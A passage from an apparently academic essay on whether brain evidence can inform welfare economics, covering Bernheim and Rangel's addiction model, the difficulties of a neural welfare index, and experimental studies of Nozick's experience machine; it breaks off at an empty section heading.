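If P* ranks two options using the full set of choices, leaving some choices out cannot reverse that ranking, as long as some choices between the two remain. If the person never chose one option over the other in the full set, he never did so in the smaller set either. But where the full set gives no ranking, an analyst can produce either ranking by deciding which choices to leave out. The ranking of the drinker's options therefore depends on the claim that his choice in the bar was mistaken and his choice on Monday was not.

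### False forecast, strong urge or new taste

The model depends on dopamine carrying a forecast, but Berridge and Kringelbach raise doubts about whether it does. If the drinker's dopamine system makes a false prediction, he resembles someone who acted on false information. But if it only gives him a strong urge, the planner may have no false information to correct.

Bernheim and Rangel themselves quote an account of a heroin addict who rushed out to find the drug while knowing that it was "a disastrous course of action for him". Unlike the tourist who has not seen the truck, he was consciously well informed, and the error, if there was one, was in a process he could not correct by thinking. His judgement at that moment agreed with what he would have chosen in advance. That is a good reason to discount what he did, but it rests on his loss of control, while Bernheim's argument is about information.

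Other users' tastes may really have changed. Bernheim and Rangel contrast their view with Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction, in which addictive goods differ from other goods only in how their benefits and harms are spread over time. Even Bernheim and Rangel assume that the more addicted a user is, the more pleasure he gains from taking the drug rather than abstaining. If so, part of what looks like an exaggerated forecast may be an accurate forecast of this larger gain.

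The choice on Monday morning may also rest on a bad forecast. Bernheim acknowledges that a cue can make the drinker feel better or worse, but presumes that the drinker considers this when deciding whether to bind himself. Kahneman and Sugden pointed out that people often forecast their feelings badly. Someone who feels calm may underestimate how unpleasant a craving will be. An analyst who sets aside only the choices made in the bar assumes that the forecast made there is worse than Monday's. The drug's effect on dopamine is some evidence for this, but no one has compared the two forecasting errors in the same people.

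The evidence also describes a general mechanism, while the analyst has to judge particular choices. Bernheim and Rangel stress that drug use is sometimes rational, because a person can think it over and agree with the impulse, but they admit that it is very difficult to tell whether a given choice was rational. A former drinker might decide, after weeks of thought, to have one glass of champagne at his daughter's wedding. He would be among drinkers with a glass in front of him, so a rule that removes every choice made near a cue would remove this one too.

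### When the person stands by what he wants

The rat experiments suggest that a person can want something much more than he will like it. That would be a mistake if he wanted it only for pleasure. But people climb mountains, finish difficult books and visit relatives for other reasons, and a climber who expects to be cold and frightened has made no error if he is. Treating all wanting without liking as a mistake would assume the hedonist theory of welfare.

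Bernheim and Rangel's rule partly protects a person who endorses what he wants. Suppose another drinker chooses to drink in the bar and, on Monday morning, also turns down any commitment that would stop him. If an economist ignores the choices he makes in the bar, the remaining ones still favour drinking. The economist cannot use the brain evidence to overrule him, because it only helps decide which choices to count when they conflict. The protection is weaker for someone who meets cues everywhere, since the economist may have no choices left to rank the options by.

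Rangel sorts such cases by difficulty in the slides *Neuroscience Meets Welfare Economics*. An addict who wants to quit but gives in to cravings is an easy case, because he regards the lapses as mistakes, and a policy that prevents them doesn't change his view of his own welfare. A harder case is someone who would come to love literature only if others forced him to read it. He might be grateful for the policy later, but he didn't want it when it began.

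Rangel's hardest cases include a psychopath who receives a treatment that makes him feel empathy and guilt. He did not want to change, and afterwards he is satisfied with the treatment only 10 per cent of the time. The treatment has changed the standard by which he judges his life, and he does not apply the new standard consistently. More information about his brain would not settle which standard to use. Long-term addiction may be a similar case if it changes what people care about as well as what they expect.

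### What behaviour can show without a scan

Much of the evidence that addicts make mistakes comes from what they do and say. Bernheim and Rangel report that 70 per cent of American smokers in 2000 said they wanted to quit completely, and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day while trying to quit. Only 4.7 per cent abstained for more than three months. Recovering alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. Some addicts describe their drug use as a mistake even while using the drug.

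Behaviour also supports the role of cues. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often after returning home than other young male addicts. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans encountered fewer reminders of the drug. But the soldiers had also left a war, and probably differed from other addicts in why they had started, so these factors may also explain the difference.

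Bernheim and Rangel argue that consumption data alone cannot show how often people make mistakes, because it is always possible to say that people prefer whatever they choose. One of the rival theories they mention is a model of temptation by their critics Gul and Pesendorfer, in which a person cares about which options are within reach as well as about the one he picks. Each option has a considered value, u, and a pull, v. The value of having a set of options is:

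max(u + v) − max v

Each maximum is the highest figure among the available options. Suppose staying sober has u = 3 and v = 0, while drinking has u = 1 and v = 4. If sobriety is the only option, the value is 3. If both are available, the person drinks, because 1 + 4 is more than 3 + 0, and the value is 5 − 4 = 1. Staying sober would have given 3 − 4 = −1.

Like Bernheim's drinker, this person would bind himself on Monday and, if he could not, would drink on Friday. But on this theory neither choice is a mistake, because drinking is the better option once the drink is in front of him. Both theories imply that he gains from being able to bind himself, but they differ on whether drinking on Friday is a mistake. His choices are consistent with both theories.

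Bernheim and Rangel suggest telling such theories apart by comparing people's intentions with their actions, for instance by counting how many smokers who decide to quit have relapsed within a week. This would help without requiring brain data. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* presents a more recent model that also yields testable predictions from choices combined with other kinds of data. Brain evidence seems most useful for explaining why a lapse is more likely to be the mistake than the intention it breaks. A commitment alone does not show this, because the man in the bar might be just as willing to throw away tomorrow's disulfiram.

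Many addicts stop without treatment, and *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* notes that Bernheim and Rangel did not explicitly consider how this happens. It extends their model so that as a user ages, the payoff from the drug declines and his control over the impulse increases. This makes the model more realistic but harder to use to identify mistaken choices, because the same cue may overwhelm a person at 25 but not at 45.

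### Gul and Pesendorfer's objection

In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides for a talk, Gul and Pesendorfer reject any use of brain evidence to judge welfare. They argue that economists' notion of welfare is a definition rather than a theory, so evidence cannot refute it. It can only be replaced by another definition, and they think neuroeconomics has none to offer. They also say that standard models contain no claims about the brain, so a discovery about the brain cannot contradict those models.

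Their other objection is that an economist's job is to take people's preferences as given and evaluate institutions such as markets and taxes. They see using brain data to tell a drinker that he is wrong about what is good for him as closer to therapy or, in their words, "a form of social activism".

Econlib (2006) accepted part of this reasoning, agreeing that a study of cats could not disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complained that Gul and Pesendorfer almost make economics a separate subject by definition. In *The Case For Mindless Economics, 10 years on* (Noahpinion, 2015), the economist Noah Smith objected that every standard of welfare, including one based on choices, involves a value judgement. His examples are different ways of adding up the welfare of many people, which is a separate question from what makes one person better off. But his point applies to that question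 too, because seeing someone choose a drink does not establish that it was good for him. Smith also conceded that neuroscience had so far contributed little to economics, as Gul and Pesendorfer had warned.

Bernheim's reply to Gul and Pesendorfer is stronger because he shares their starting point and offers no rival definition of welfare. He uses brain evidence only to find out whether a choice was informed, a question economists already ask when a seller lies to a buyer. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that a lie is a fact about the market, while a distorted dopamine signal is a fact about the buyer. That difference matters for deciding what a government should regulate, but it seems less important for deciding whether the buyer got what he wanted.

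### Who decides which choices to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge a danger in their own proposal, which is that officials who may treat some choices as mistakes can condemn almost any way of life, including a person's religion or sexuality, as contrary to that person's "true" interests. Psychiatrists long classified homosexuality as a disorder. Bernheim and Rangel say they did so mainly because it departed from a norm, rather than because they had hard evidence that a decision process had failed. They want a high standard of scientific evidence to be met before anyone overrides a choice.

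A threshold helps only if the people applying it can tell a malfunction from a difference they dislike. Robert Heath had electrodes in his patient's brain and still treated the man's homosexuality as something to cure. Neuroscientists can describe how a process works, but to call it a malfunction they also need a view of what the process is for. The case for calling addiction a malfunction is stronger because many addicts themselves say their drug use is a mistake.

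The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli has challenged the wider case for basing paternalism on the sciences of decision-making. Even if a scan proved that a choice was mistaken, a government would still have to show that interfering would leave the person better off. This can be hard to show, as with taxes on addictive goods. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi assume that smokers give too much weight to immediate pleasure, and they argued for high cigarette taxes. But in Bernheim and Rangel's model, compulsive use responds little to price, so a tax mostly discourages deliberate users and takes money from addicts.

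In Bernheim and Rangel's simulations, the best policy was to subsidise a drug resembling heroin by 11 per cent of its price and one resembling cigarettes by 17 per cent. They left out harm to other people, which could justify a tax instead, and described the results as preliminary. When they also allowed a subsidy for rehabilitation, the best subsidy for the cigarette-like drug rose to 91 per cent, and they could not explain why. The figures are not a sound basis for policy, but they show that two theories can both imply that people smoke too much, even though one supports taxing cigarettes and the other supports subsidising them.

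Bernheim and Rangel put more weight on policies that help people control themselves without forcing a choice on them. For example, a pharmacy could fill prescriptions for an addictive drug only on the day after the order. A recovering heroin user could then decide in advance when to have access, and couldn't get the drug on a sudden craving. No official would have to decide which of his choices were mistakes, but a person who had calmly decided to take the drug that evening would also have to wait.

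## Whether a brain index could replace choice

Bernheim would use brain evidence only to decide which choices to trust. A bolder proposal is to judge welfare by a neural welfare index, a number computed from a person's brain activity that represents how well off she is. Even if hedonists are right that welfare is only how good or bad a person's experience feels, researchers would still have to measure that feeling without relying on the choices and reports that the index is meant to replace.

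### From brain activity to one number

Bernheim lists five tasks for anyone building an index: finding the brain regions whose activity reflects welfare, making sure none are missed, filtering out unrelated activity in those regions, combining the activity across regions into one number, and combining the numbers from different moments.

Bernheim considers finding the relevant brain regions in some ways the least troublesome of the tasks. But researchers can find these regions only by correlating brain activity with choices or reports, so the index depends on choices or reports from the start.

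Showing that no region is missing is harder, because finding one signal of welfare is no evidence that there are no others. Bernheim expects designers to favour what they can easily measure, perhaps physical sensations over more abstract emotions. Suppose a school compares two lunch schemes, one of which serves tastier food but makes the poorer children queue separately. An index that measured the children's enjoyment of the food but not their shame would score that scheme higher. The brain signatures for pain and for disturbing pictures each miss most of what the other detects, which suggests that the risk is real.

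Brain regions also have more than one function, so a reading can include activity unrelated to how pleasant an experience is. Bernheim worries that this activity may vary with the situation, for example with how complicated it is, in which case averaging would not remove it as it would random noise. Suppose two pension forms are equally unpleasant, but the longer one adds a point to the reading because it takes more thought. The average of a thousand readings for the longer form will still be a point too high, and the large sample will make researchers more confident in it.

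The designers then need to choose a weight for each region. If a new job raises activity by 3 in one relevant region and lowers it by 2 in another, the total is +1 with equal weights and −1 if the second region counts double. The designers could choose the weights that best predict people's reports, but then the reports would determine how much one feeling counts relative to another.

Designers would not need to choose weights if the brain already combined everything into a single signal. Read Montague and Gregory Berns argued in 2002 that an animal could not choose between different kinds of reward unless its nervous system converted their values to a common scale. Fumagalli (2011), in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, replies that the evidence is compatible with several accounts of how the brain does this, in how many stages and in which areas. Different rewards often engage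 different circuits, and most of the evidence comes from very restricted tasks. Hedonists have a further reason for caution, because a scale that the brain uses for choosing would presumably measure decision utility, which might reflect wanting instead of pleasure.

There may also be no overall level of happiness for a brain index to measure. Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience only when they have to, for instance to make a choice or answer a question about their well-being. If so, asking people how happy they are partly creates the quantity being measured. A hedonist could reply that each moment has an overall pleasantness whether or not anyone sums it up, but she would need evidence for this besides people's answers.

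### When the measures agree

Some happiness researchers have tried to validate their measures by showing that reported feelings, bodily measurements and brain activity are correlated. Bernheim calls this argument circular. The correlations show that the measures have something in common, but not that it is welfare. The measures could all reflect how strong the feeling is, which brain models have so far predicted better than whether the feeling is good or bad.

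The circularity matters most when the measures disagree. Kahneman and his colleagues wrote that researchers could derive the pleasantness of a moment from immediate reports or from physiological indices. Fumagalli objects that the two can differ considerably and that it is unclear which is more accurate. Suppose a woman rates a film 3 out of 10 while her brain index reads 8. If the designers built the index from correlations with choice and let it overrule her rating, they are treating choice as better evidence than reports and could use choice instead. If they built it from correlations with reports, the index estimates a rating she has already given.

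Researchers could avoid this dilemma for some purposes, because reports are more reliable in some settings than in others. They could build an index from reports that people give promptly, in private and with no reason to lie, then apply it where people are embarrassed or stand to gain from exaggerating. They would have to show that reports are accurate in the first setting, and that brain activity relates to feeling in the same way in the second. Embarrassment might change the brain activity as well as the answer. Even if the method worked, honest reports would remain the standard, and the index would stand in for them where they are hard to get.

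### Opposite rankings from the same data

Bernheim also puts the problem in the language of identification. Economists say that data identify a quantity if, together with stated assumptions, they leave only one possible value for it. To rank situations, an index needs only to identify their order. He writes welfare and reported happiness as:

u = V(s, E)

h = R(u, s, E)

E is a person's situation, including relevant past events, and s is the brain activity it causes. Her welfare is u, and the happiness she reports is h. The function V maps s and E to u, and R maps u, s and E to h. The report can depend directly on s because one sensation may be especially noticeable when she is asked, and directly on E because recent experience may change what she means by a rating of "four". Researchers observe h and part of s, but not u, V or R.

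Suppose a woman tries two jobs. Her brain reading is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, and she rates her happiness as 5 and then 7. The table gives two explanations of these figures.

| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Brain reading, s | 1 | 2 |
| Reported happiness, h | 5 | 7 |
| **Explanation 1:** welfare equals the brain reading | u = 1 | u = 2 |
| Report, if h = 3 + 2u | 5 | 7 |
| **Explanation 2:** the second job also costs autonomy worth 2 | u = 1 | u = 0 |
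| Report, if h = 3 + 2u, plus 4 in the second job | 5 | 7 |

If the first explanation is right, she is better off in the second job. The other explanation is that having no say over her work harms her more than the job's pleasures benefit her, but her reports there are four points too high, perhaps because her new colleagues are miserable and she has begun to judge her happiness against theirs. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but they imply opposite rankings of the jobs.

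Data from more jobs would not help by themselves, since each job could have its own hidden effect on her welfare and on how she reports it. An analyst can pick any welfare figure for each job, attribute the gap between that figure and s to the circumstances, and attribute whatever is left over in h to the way she reports. Bernheim shows that an analyst can always do this, even if welfare must respond to brain activity and reports must respond to welfare.

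A hedonist might object that if feelings depend only on the brain, losing autonomy can make the woman feel worse only by changing her brain activity, so E should drop out of V. But researchers record only part of s, and the unrecorded part could have the effect that the example assigns to autonomy. Even a complete recording would not be enough to infer her welfare from her reports, because reports can respond to brain activity directly as well as through welfare. If u = −s and h = 3 + u + 3s, and s rises from 1 to 2 between the two jobs, her welfare u falls from −1 to −2 while her reports h rise from 5 to 7.

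Bernheim challenges supporters of such an index to state and justify the assumptions that would identify welfare. He gives one set that would work, in which reports always rise with welfare and depend on nothing else. Reports alone would then rank every situation correctly, so the brain scan would be unnecessary. He considers these assumptions untenable, along with all the others he has examined.

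### Choice has the same problem

Choices do not identify felt welfare either. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, shows this with a man who must either split some money fairly with a partner or keep all of it. His welfare is:

u = f(x) − α × (virtue of the best available option − virtue of x)

Here x is the option he gets, f(x) is how much he enjoys it, and the rest is his guilt at having passed over something more virtuous. Suppose the fair split has an f of 5 and a virtue of 1, keeping everything has an f of 10 and a virtue of 0, and α is 100. His welfare is 5 if he chooses the fair split and 10 − 100 = −90 if he chooses to keep everything, so he always splits the money. But if someone else imposed the unfair division, he would have no reason for guilt and his welfare would be 10. Offering to let someone else decide might not reveal this, because he might feel guilty about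 accepting the offer.

Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had made a related criticism of economists in 2005, arguing that if wanting and liking diverge, choices do not show what people like, and economists need another way to measure it.

Bernheim avoids the problem because he defines welfare by choice itself. He suggests several reasons to respect choices, including that a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government. A hedonist, who holds that welfare is felt experience, cannot define it by choice. On the hedonist's view, choice and brain activity are both fallible evidence of welfare, and Bernheim's proof gives no reason to prefer either.

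A hedonist who prefers the index would still have to show that it makes smaller errors than choice does, or at least different ones. One possible test would use the cold-water experiment, in which most participants chose to repeat the longer trial even though it involved more discomfort. If an index built from other experiences tracked that extra discomfort, it would have corrected their choice. But this result alone would show only that the index can match ratings given at the time, which are much cheaper to collect.

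### Learning from imperfect instruments

Other sciences also began with indicators that nobody could check against the truth. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Later they used thermometers to correct the sense of touch, as when the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other, and found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

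In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer similarly argues against relying on a single method, since other methods can make up for its limits.

Three imperfect measures can reveal how good each one is, even if nobody ever observes the quantity they measure. Suppose reports, a brain index and a score for facial expressions each consist of welfare plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to welfare and to one another. Reports correlate at 0.4 with the brain index and at 0.3 with the facial score, and those two correlate with each other at 0.2. The square of the correlation between reports and welfare is then:

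(0.4 × 0.3) / 0.2 = 0.6

Reports therefore correlate with welfare at about 0.77. The same method gives about 0.52 for the brain index and 0.39 for the facial score.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the three measures are unrelated, and that the measures all track welfare and not something else, such as excitement. Researchers would have to support both assumptions. An index fitted to reports will copy some of their errors, which raises the correlation between the two and makes both look more accurate than they are. Research on pleasure also has no theory as precise as the theory of heat, which eventually tied temperature to other measurable quantities and let physicists test a thermometer against more than other thermometers.

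### What weaker assumptions could establish

Bernheim's proof shows only that the second explanation of the two jobs is possible. In that explanation, the hidden loss lowers welfare by 2, which would normally lower the report by 4, but the woman happens to inflate her report by exactly 4. This could easily happen once, but if the brain reading and the reports fitted h = 3 + 2s in 50 different jobs, a hidden loss and an inflated report would have to cancel out every time they occurred. An analyst who assumes that hidden losses and reporting errors are unrelated can dismiss this as too great a coincidence, without assuming that either is zero.

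But the agreement is no coincidence if the designers chose the index's weights to match the same reports. To rule this out, they would have to fix the weights first and then test them in new kinds of situations. The losses and the errors in the reports might also have a common cause. Someone who gets used to having no say at work may lower her standards, which would inflate her reports by roughly as much as the loss would have reduced them. Real measurements fit much less closely than in this example, so the index could still miss considerable losses.

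The analyst could also try to establish an upper limit on the reporting error. In the example, a one-point gain in welfare adds two points to the report, and the second report is two points higher than the first. If circumstances and vivid sensations cannot inflate the second report, relative to the first, by two points or more, the woman must be better off in the second job. The analyst needs evidence for the limit but doesn't need to know the exact error. The conclusion is again based on the reports, so a scan would be useful only if it helped to establish the limit.

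In *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) do part of what Bernheim demands for happiness surveys. They identify the crucial assumptions behind existing attempts to infer welfare from such surveys, including cases where choice data are missing or hard to interpret, and review the evidence on those assumptions. A brain index would need a similar examination, which would also have to cover assumptions about how the readings relate to feelings in people and situations outside the original experiments.

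### Adding up moments

The last of Bernheim's five tasks is to combine readings over time. Suppose a man can either go to a concert on Friday or take a trip on Saturday. His index would read 8 on Friday and 1 on Saturday with the concert, and 5 on both days with the trip. If each reading measures only how he feels at the time, the trip is better by 10 to 9. But part of Friday's reading may depend on what he expects on Saturday. If that part is the pleasure of looking forward to the trip, he feels it on Friday and the sum is correct. If Friday's signal is instead his brain's estimate of the whole weekend, adding Saturday's reading would count Saturday twice. The right comparison would then use only Friday's readings, and the concert would be better by 8 to 5.

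Bernheim asks how anyone would tell these cases apart. According to the 2011 thesis, anticipating or remembering an experience is likely to cause brain activity separate from any pleasure it brings.

Even if every reading measured only present feeling, the designers would need rules for combining them. Kahneman proposed four conditions in 2000 under which an analyst can summarise a period by how long a person spent at each level of pleasure or pain:

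- **Inclusiveness:** each reading already reflects the effects of earlier events and of what the person expects.
- **Separability:** the order of the moments makes no difference to the total.
- **Time neutrality:** all moments count equally, whenever they occur.
- **Ordinality:** for any two moments, it is possible to say which felt better, or that they felt equally good.

Fumagalli disputes all of them. How pleasant a nap is depends on whether the person spent the day asleep or doing hard calculations, so the order of events seems to matter. Inclusiveness would solve this problem, because each reading would already include the effects of earlier events. But Fumagalli objects that its supporters give no way to check that a reading includes everything it should. Fumagalli adds that past experiences can affect present feelings in ways that neither the person nor the available physiological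 measures detect.

He challenges time neutrality with Derek Parfit's argument that a person may have reason to care less about her distant future if she will then have only weak psychological links to who she is now. Ordinality is also in doubt because people may be unable to compare very different experiences, such as excruciating physical pain and profound depression. A hedonist could say that one of these feels worse even if the sufferer can't tell which. But reports could not confirm this, so the hedonist could not use it to calibrate an index.

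Fumagalli's example of a first date raises a more practical difficulty. The memory may give pleasure for years or become painful, depending on how the relationship turns out, so a scan during the date would record only a small part of its effect on welfare. Kahneman's theory can accommodate this by counting the later feelings when they occur. But to evaluate a policy with lasting effects, researchers would have to keep recording for years or predict the later readings.

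A brain reading also does not show how to trade intensity against time, such as whether a minute at level 3 is worth three minutes at level 1. In Kahneman and colleagues' formula, the analyst adds up v(u(t)), where v determines how much each level of pleasure counts. Suppose one evening has 60 minutes at level 1 and another has 25 minutes at level 3, with the remaining time neutral. If v(u) = u, the totals are 60 and 75, so the shorter, stronger pleasure counts for more. If v(u) = √u, they are 60 and about 43, so the longer one counts for more.

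The designers could ask people to make this trade, but people who look back on an episode hardly take its length into account. If the designers chose v to match such judgements, they would build this duration neglect into the index. They would probably do the same if they scanned people remembering an episode instead of living through it. To avoid this, someone has to decide that duration should count, and how much.

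### Comparing one person with another

Fumagalli uses the example of Adam and Eve to show why it is difficult to compare people's enjoyment. After eating the forbidden fruit, Adam says he "really liked" it and Eve says she "liked" it. Both are sincere and know how they feel, but Adam may not have enjoyed it more, because they may use the words differently. Averaging over many people reduces this problem but does not remove it if whole groups use a scale differently.

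A scan doesn't depend on words, but it still doesn't show how one person's pleasure compares with another's. Suppose the fruit raises Adam's index by 2 and Eve's by 1. If a point means the same for both of them, Adam enjoyed it twice as much. But the size of an fMRI response also depends on a person's blood vessels, among other things. If Eve's response is half as large as Adam's for the same pleasure, they enjoyed the fruit equally. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how much each of them had enjoyed something else.

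Kahneman hoped that the neutral point on the scale of pleasure would allow comparisons between people. At best it gives their scales a common zero, but the units may still differ, just as two thermometers can both read 0 in freezing water and have degrees of different sizes. A shared zero could show that Adam is above neutral and Eve is below it, but not whether his pleasure outweighs her discomfort. Fumagalli also questions how informative the zero is, since someone might feel neutral about things as different as reading *The Brothers Karamazov*, dreaming of a walk on Mars and counting blades of grass.

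To compare feelings between people, researchers would have to know which brain differences affect feeling, because no two people are in exactly the same brain state. This is true even if, as a supporter of the index could argue, feelings depend on the brain alone and two people in identical brain states must feel the same. The evidence so far, including the evidence for the Neurologic Pain Signature, supports comparisons within one person better than comparisons between people.

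Choice is little help in comparing pleasure between people, because a person's choices show only the order of her own preferences. A brain index would instead have to improve on the rough comparisons people already make from faces, words and circumstances. It might do so one day, but it would still need the assumption that similar brain activity feels similar to different people.

### The search for "true utility"

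*The Futile Search for True Utility* (Fumagalli, 2013) doubts that economists should base the theory of choice on any psychological or neural notion of utility. It distinguishes decision utility and experienced utility from neural utility, a value signal that some neuroeconomists claim to observe directly in particular brain areas. Experienced and neural utility are the candidates for "true utility" because their supporters treat them as real quantities.

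In his thesis, he considers what would follow if researchers found cells whose firing rate rose linearly with decision utility. The firing rate would still be a physical quantity, and decision utility would still be a way to describe consistent choices, so a better neural correlate of choice would be no reason to replace that description.

This is persuasive for economists who want to describe choices, but hedonists have a different aim. For them, a more serious point in the thesis is that words such as "pain" are vague. Fumagalli follows the philosopher David Papineau in arguing that research can narrow down which brain processes the word might refer to, but will typically leave several candidates. If only one of two candidate processes occurs in an anaesthetised patient, an index based on that process will register pain and an index based on the other will not. Fumagalli is therefore less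 optimistic than Kahneman, who wrote in 2000 that the prospects were "reasonably good" for an index of how pleasant and how intense a person's current experience is.

*(F)utility Exposed* (2022) argues that even accurate and reliable neural measures could not directly inform welfare analysis. A hedonist has good reason to reject this, since on her view an accurate measure of pleasure is a measure of welfare. But her objection relies on her theory of welfare, which no brain scan could confirm.

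Zhu builds this step into his framework. It separates brain data, the model of learning and choice that an analyst uses to interpret them, and the judgement of what makes someone better off. He sets four conditions for using brain data in policy:

- The signals must be valid measures of specific quantities in the model, across people and tasks.
- The analyst must rule out rival models that would lead to different conclusions about welfare, or else acknowledge them.
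- She must state and defend her standard of welfare.
- She must explain how the policy would work in practice, including how it would treat differences between people and protect their privacy.

His checklist puts the standard of welfare before any brain data. The preprint reports no new experiments, so it offers a way to examine claims about an index but no evidence that one would work. A hedonist can meet the third condition by defending hedonism, but the limited accuracy of current signatures and Bernheim's identification problem are obstacles to meeting the first two.

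Bernheim ends his case against an index with a person who chooses A over B whenever and however the choice is presented, while the index clearly favours B. Bernheim would not overrule the person, and would assume that the index had missed something important to him. That seems right if the index is as uncertain as current ones. If it were known to be accurate, a hedonist could agree that A offers something important to the person and still deny that it makes him better off.

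## Whether welfare is more than felt pleasure

Suppose researchers solved every problem of measurement and built an index that was never wrong about how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience was. To treat its readings as a measure of her welfare, they would still need an argument like this one:

1. A person's welfare consists in how pleasant or unpleasant her experience is.
2. Her brain activity fixes how pleasant or unpleasant her experience is.
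3. Therefore, her brain activity fixes her welfare.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise about welfare is hedonism. The premise about the brain means that two people whose brains were doing exactly the same thing would have equally pleasant experiences, whatever was going on around them.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought people want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. He also thought they want to be a certain kind of person, and that nobody floating in a tank can be one.

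If only pleasure mattered to welfare, someone with an ordinary life who refused a more pleasant simulated one would be mistaken about her own good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a majority's preference for reality does not prove that reality is good for people. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which holds that so many people refuse because contact with reality makes a life better. It fails if something else explains the refusals better.

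Bernheim imagines a malevolent authority that secretly attaches everyone to a machine that reproduces the brain activity of a lifetime of pleasure, while exploiting them. He expects almost everyone would find this abhorrent, and concludes that welfare must include things besides brain activity, such as autonomy, liberty and a firm grasp on reality.

His version applies directly to a neural index, because the index would give everyone on the machine an excellent score. But as an argument about welfare, his version is weaker than Nozick's, because the victims never agreed to the machine and the authority is using them. A hedonist can call that monstrous and still hold that the victims' lives go well for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the film *The Matrix*, which makes viewers think about enslavement as well as illusion. Nozick tried to exclude such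 worries in a later version of his case by having "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide the machines.

Bernheim also thinks that the importance of autonomy and reality supports judging welfare by what a person would choose when informed. This does not follow, because some people would choose the machine. By that standard, they would be better off inside it, even if they gave up their autonomy and their contact with reality.

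### Asking people who are already inside

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students given Nozick's case preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the terms of the case, such as worrying that the machine would malfunction. Others refused because of responsibilities to other people, which is a reason to choose reality but isn't evidence of which life would be better for them.

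Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a study published in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, students imagined learning that their whole life had been a computer program and that they could now unplug. One group was told nothing about their real life, another that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

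Weijers then tried to control for people's preference for the life they already have. His students advised a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either future. In a later experiment, reported in *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked people to choose for themselves and told some that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

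| Case | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 students | 16% |
| Already inside, real life not described | 24 students | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Already inside, real life rich in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| For Boris, machine far more pleasant | About 80 students | 54.5% |
| For Boris, both lives equally pleasant | 81 people online | 10% |
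| For oneself, more pleasant machine | 140 people online | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 people online | 68% |

The prison result is the least informative of De Brigard's three results, since most people would avoid prison whatever they thought of hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality in the reversed case but does not mention that reality meant prison. This omission makes the effect of the reversal look larger than it was.

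The Monaco result is more surprising because half of these students stayed in the machine, even though leaving would have given them reality and, presumably, a very pleasant life. Neither a love of pleasure nor a love of reality explains this well. De Brigard attributes it to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. If he is right, the same bias probably accounts for some of the refusals in Nozick's case, where reality is the status quo. But the groups were small. With 24 people, a result of 46 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about 28 to 65 per cent.

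Weijers estimated that rewording the offer to remove distractions raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger raised it by another 12, and removing the status quo raised it by 12 more. The status quo therefore accounts for less than a third of the total increase.

Many people also seem to prefer reality largely because the people they love are in it. When family and friends had already left for machines of their own, the share who preferred to remain in reality fell from 58 to 32 per cent. A hedonist could reply that a world without one's family would also be much less pleasant, so this experiment doesn't separate the value of real relationships from the pleasure they bring.

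De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, restates his case and adds the example of virtual worlds such as *Second Life*, where users find meaning and fulfilment. The comparison is imperfect because those users know that the world is virtual and share it with other real people, whereas someone in Nozick's tank is deceived and alone.

### How much pleasure reality is worth

In one of the two results about Boris, a small majority chose the machine, while in the other almost nobody did. Rowland reconciles them by suggesting that many people think reality is good in itself but less important than a large amount of pleasure. Suppose pleasure in the machine is worth 10, pleasure in reality is worth 6, and contact with reality is worth another 3. The machine then wins by 10 to 9. If the pleasure in both lives is worth 6, reality wins by 9 to 6. A majority for the machine is therefore no evidence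 that only pleasure matters. Weijers agrees that his result neither refutes nor supports hedonism.

Rowland's own result is also less decisive than it looks, because his participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, the answer a hedonist would give. But he asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference.

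Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, call the other difficulty a freebie. When two lives are equally pleasant, people can choose the real one without giving up any pleasure. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose it, because there is a 1 per cent chance that reality makes her life better. The 90 per cent majority therefore doesn't show that people are convinced that reality matters, or how much they would sacrifice for it. Nozick's original offer had the advantage that choosing reality meant giving up pleasure.

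Two variations are closer to what a brain index could measure. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent when they replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel better but leaves the user in touch with the world. Kelly Inglis described a machine that provides constant, heroin-like pleasure without an imaginary world, and asked students at a Chinese university whether a future in which every sentient being used one would be good. Only 5.3 per cent said yes. People apparently object much less to feeling better than to a life containing only pleasure, but Inglis asked about the future of the world, not about what is good for one person.

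### How hedonists reply

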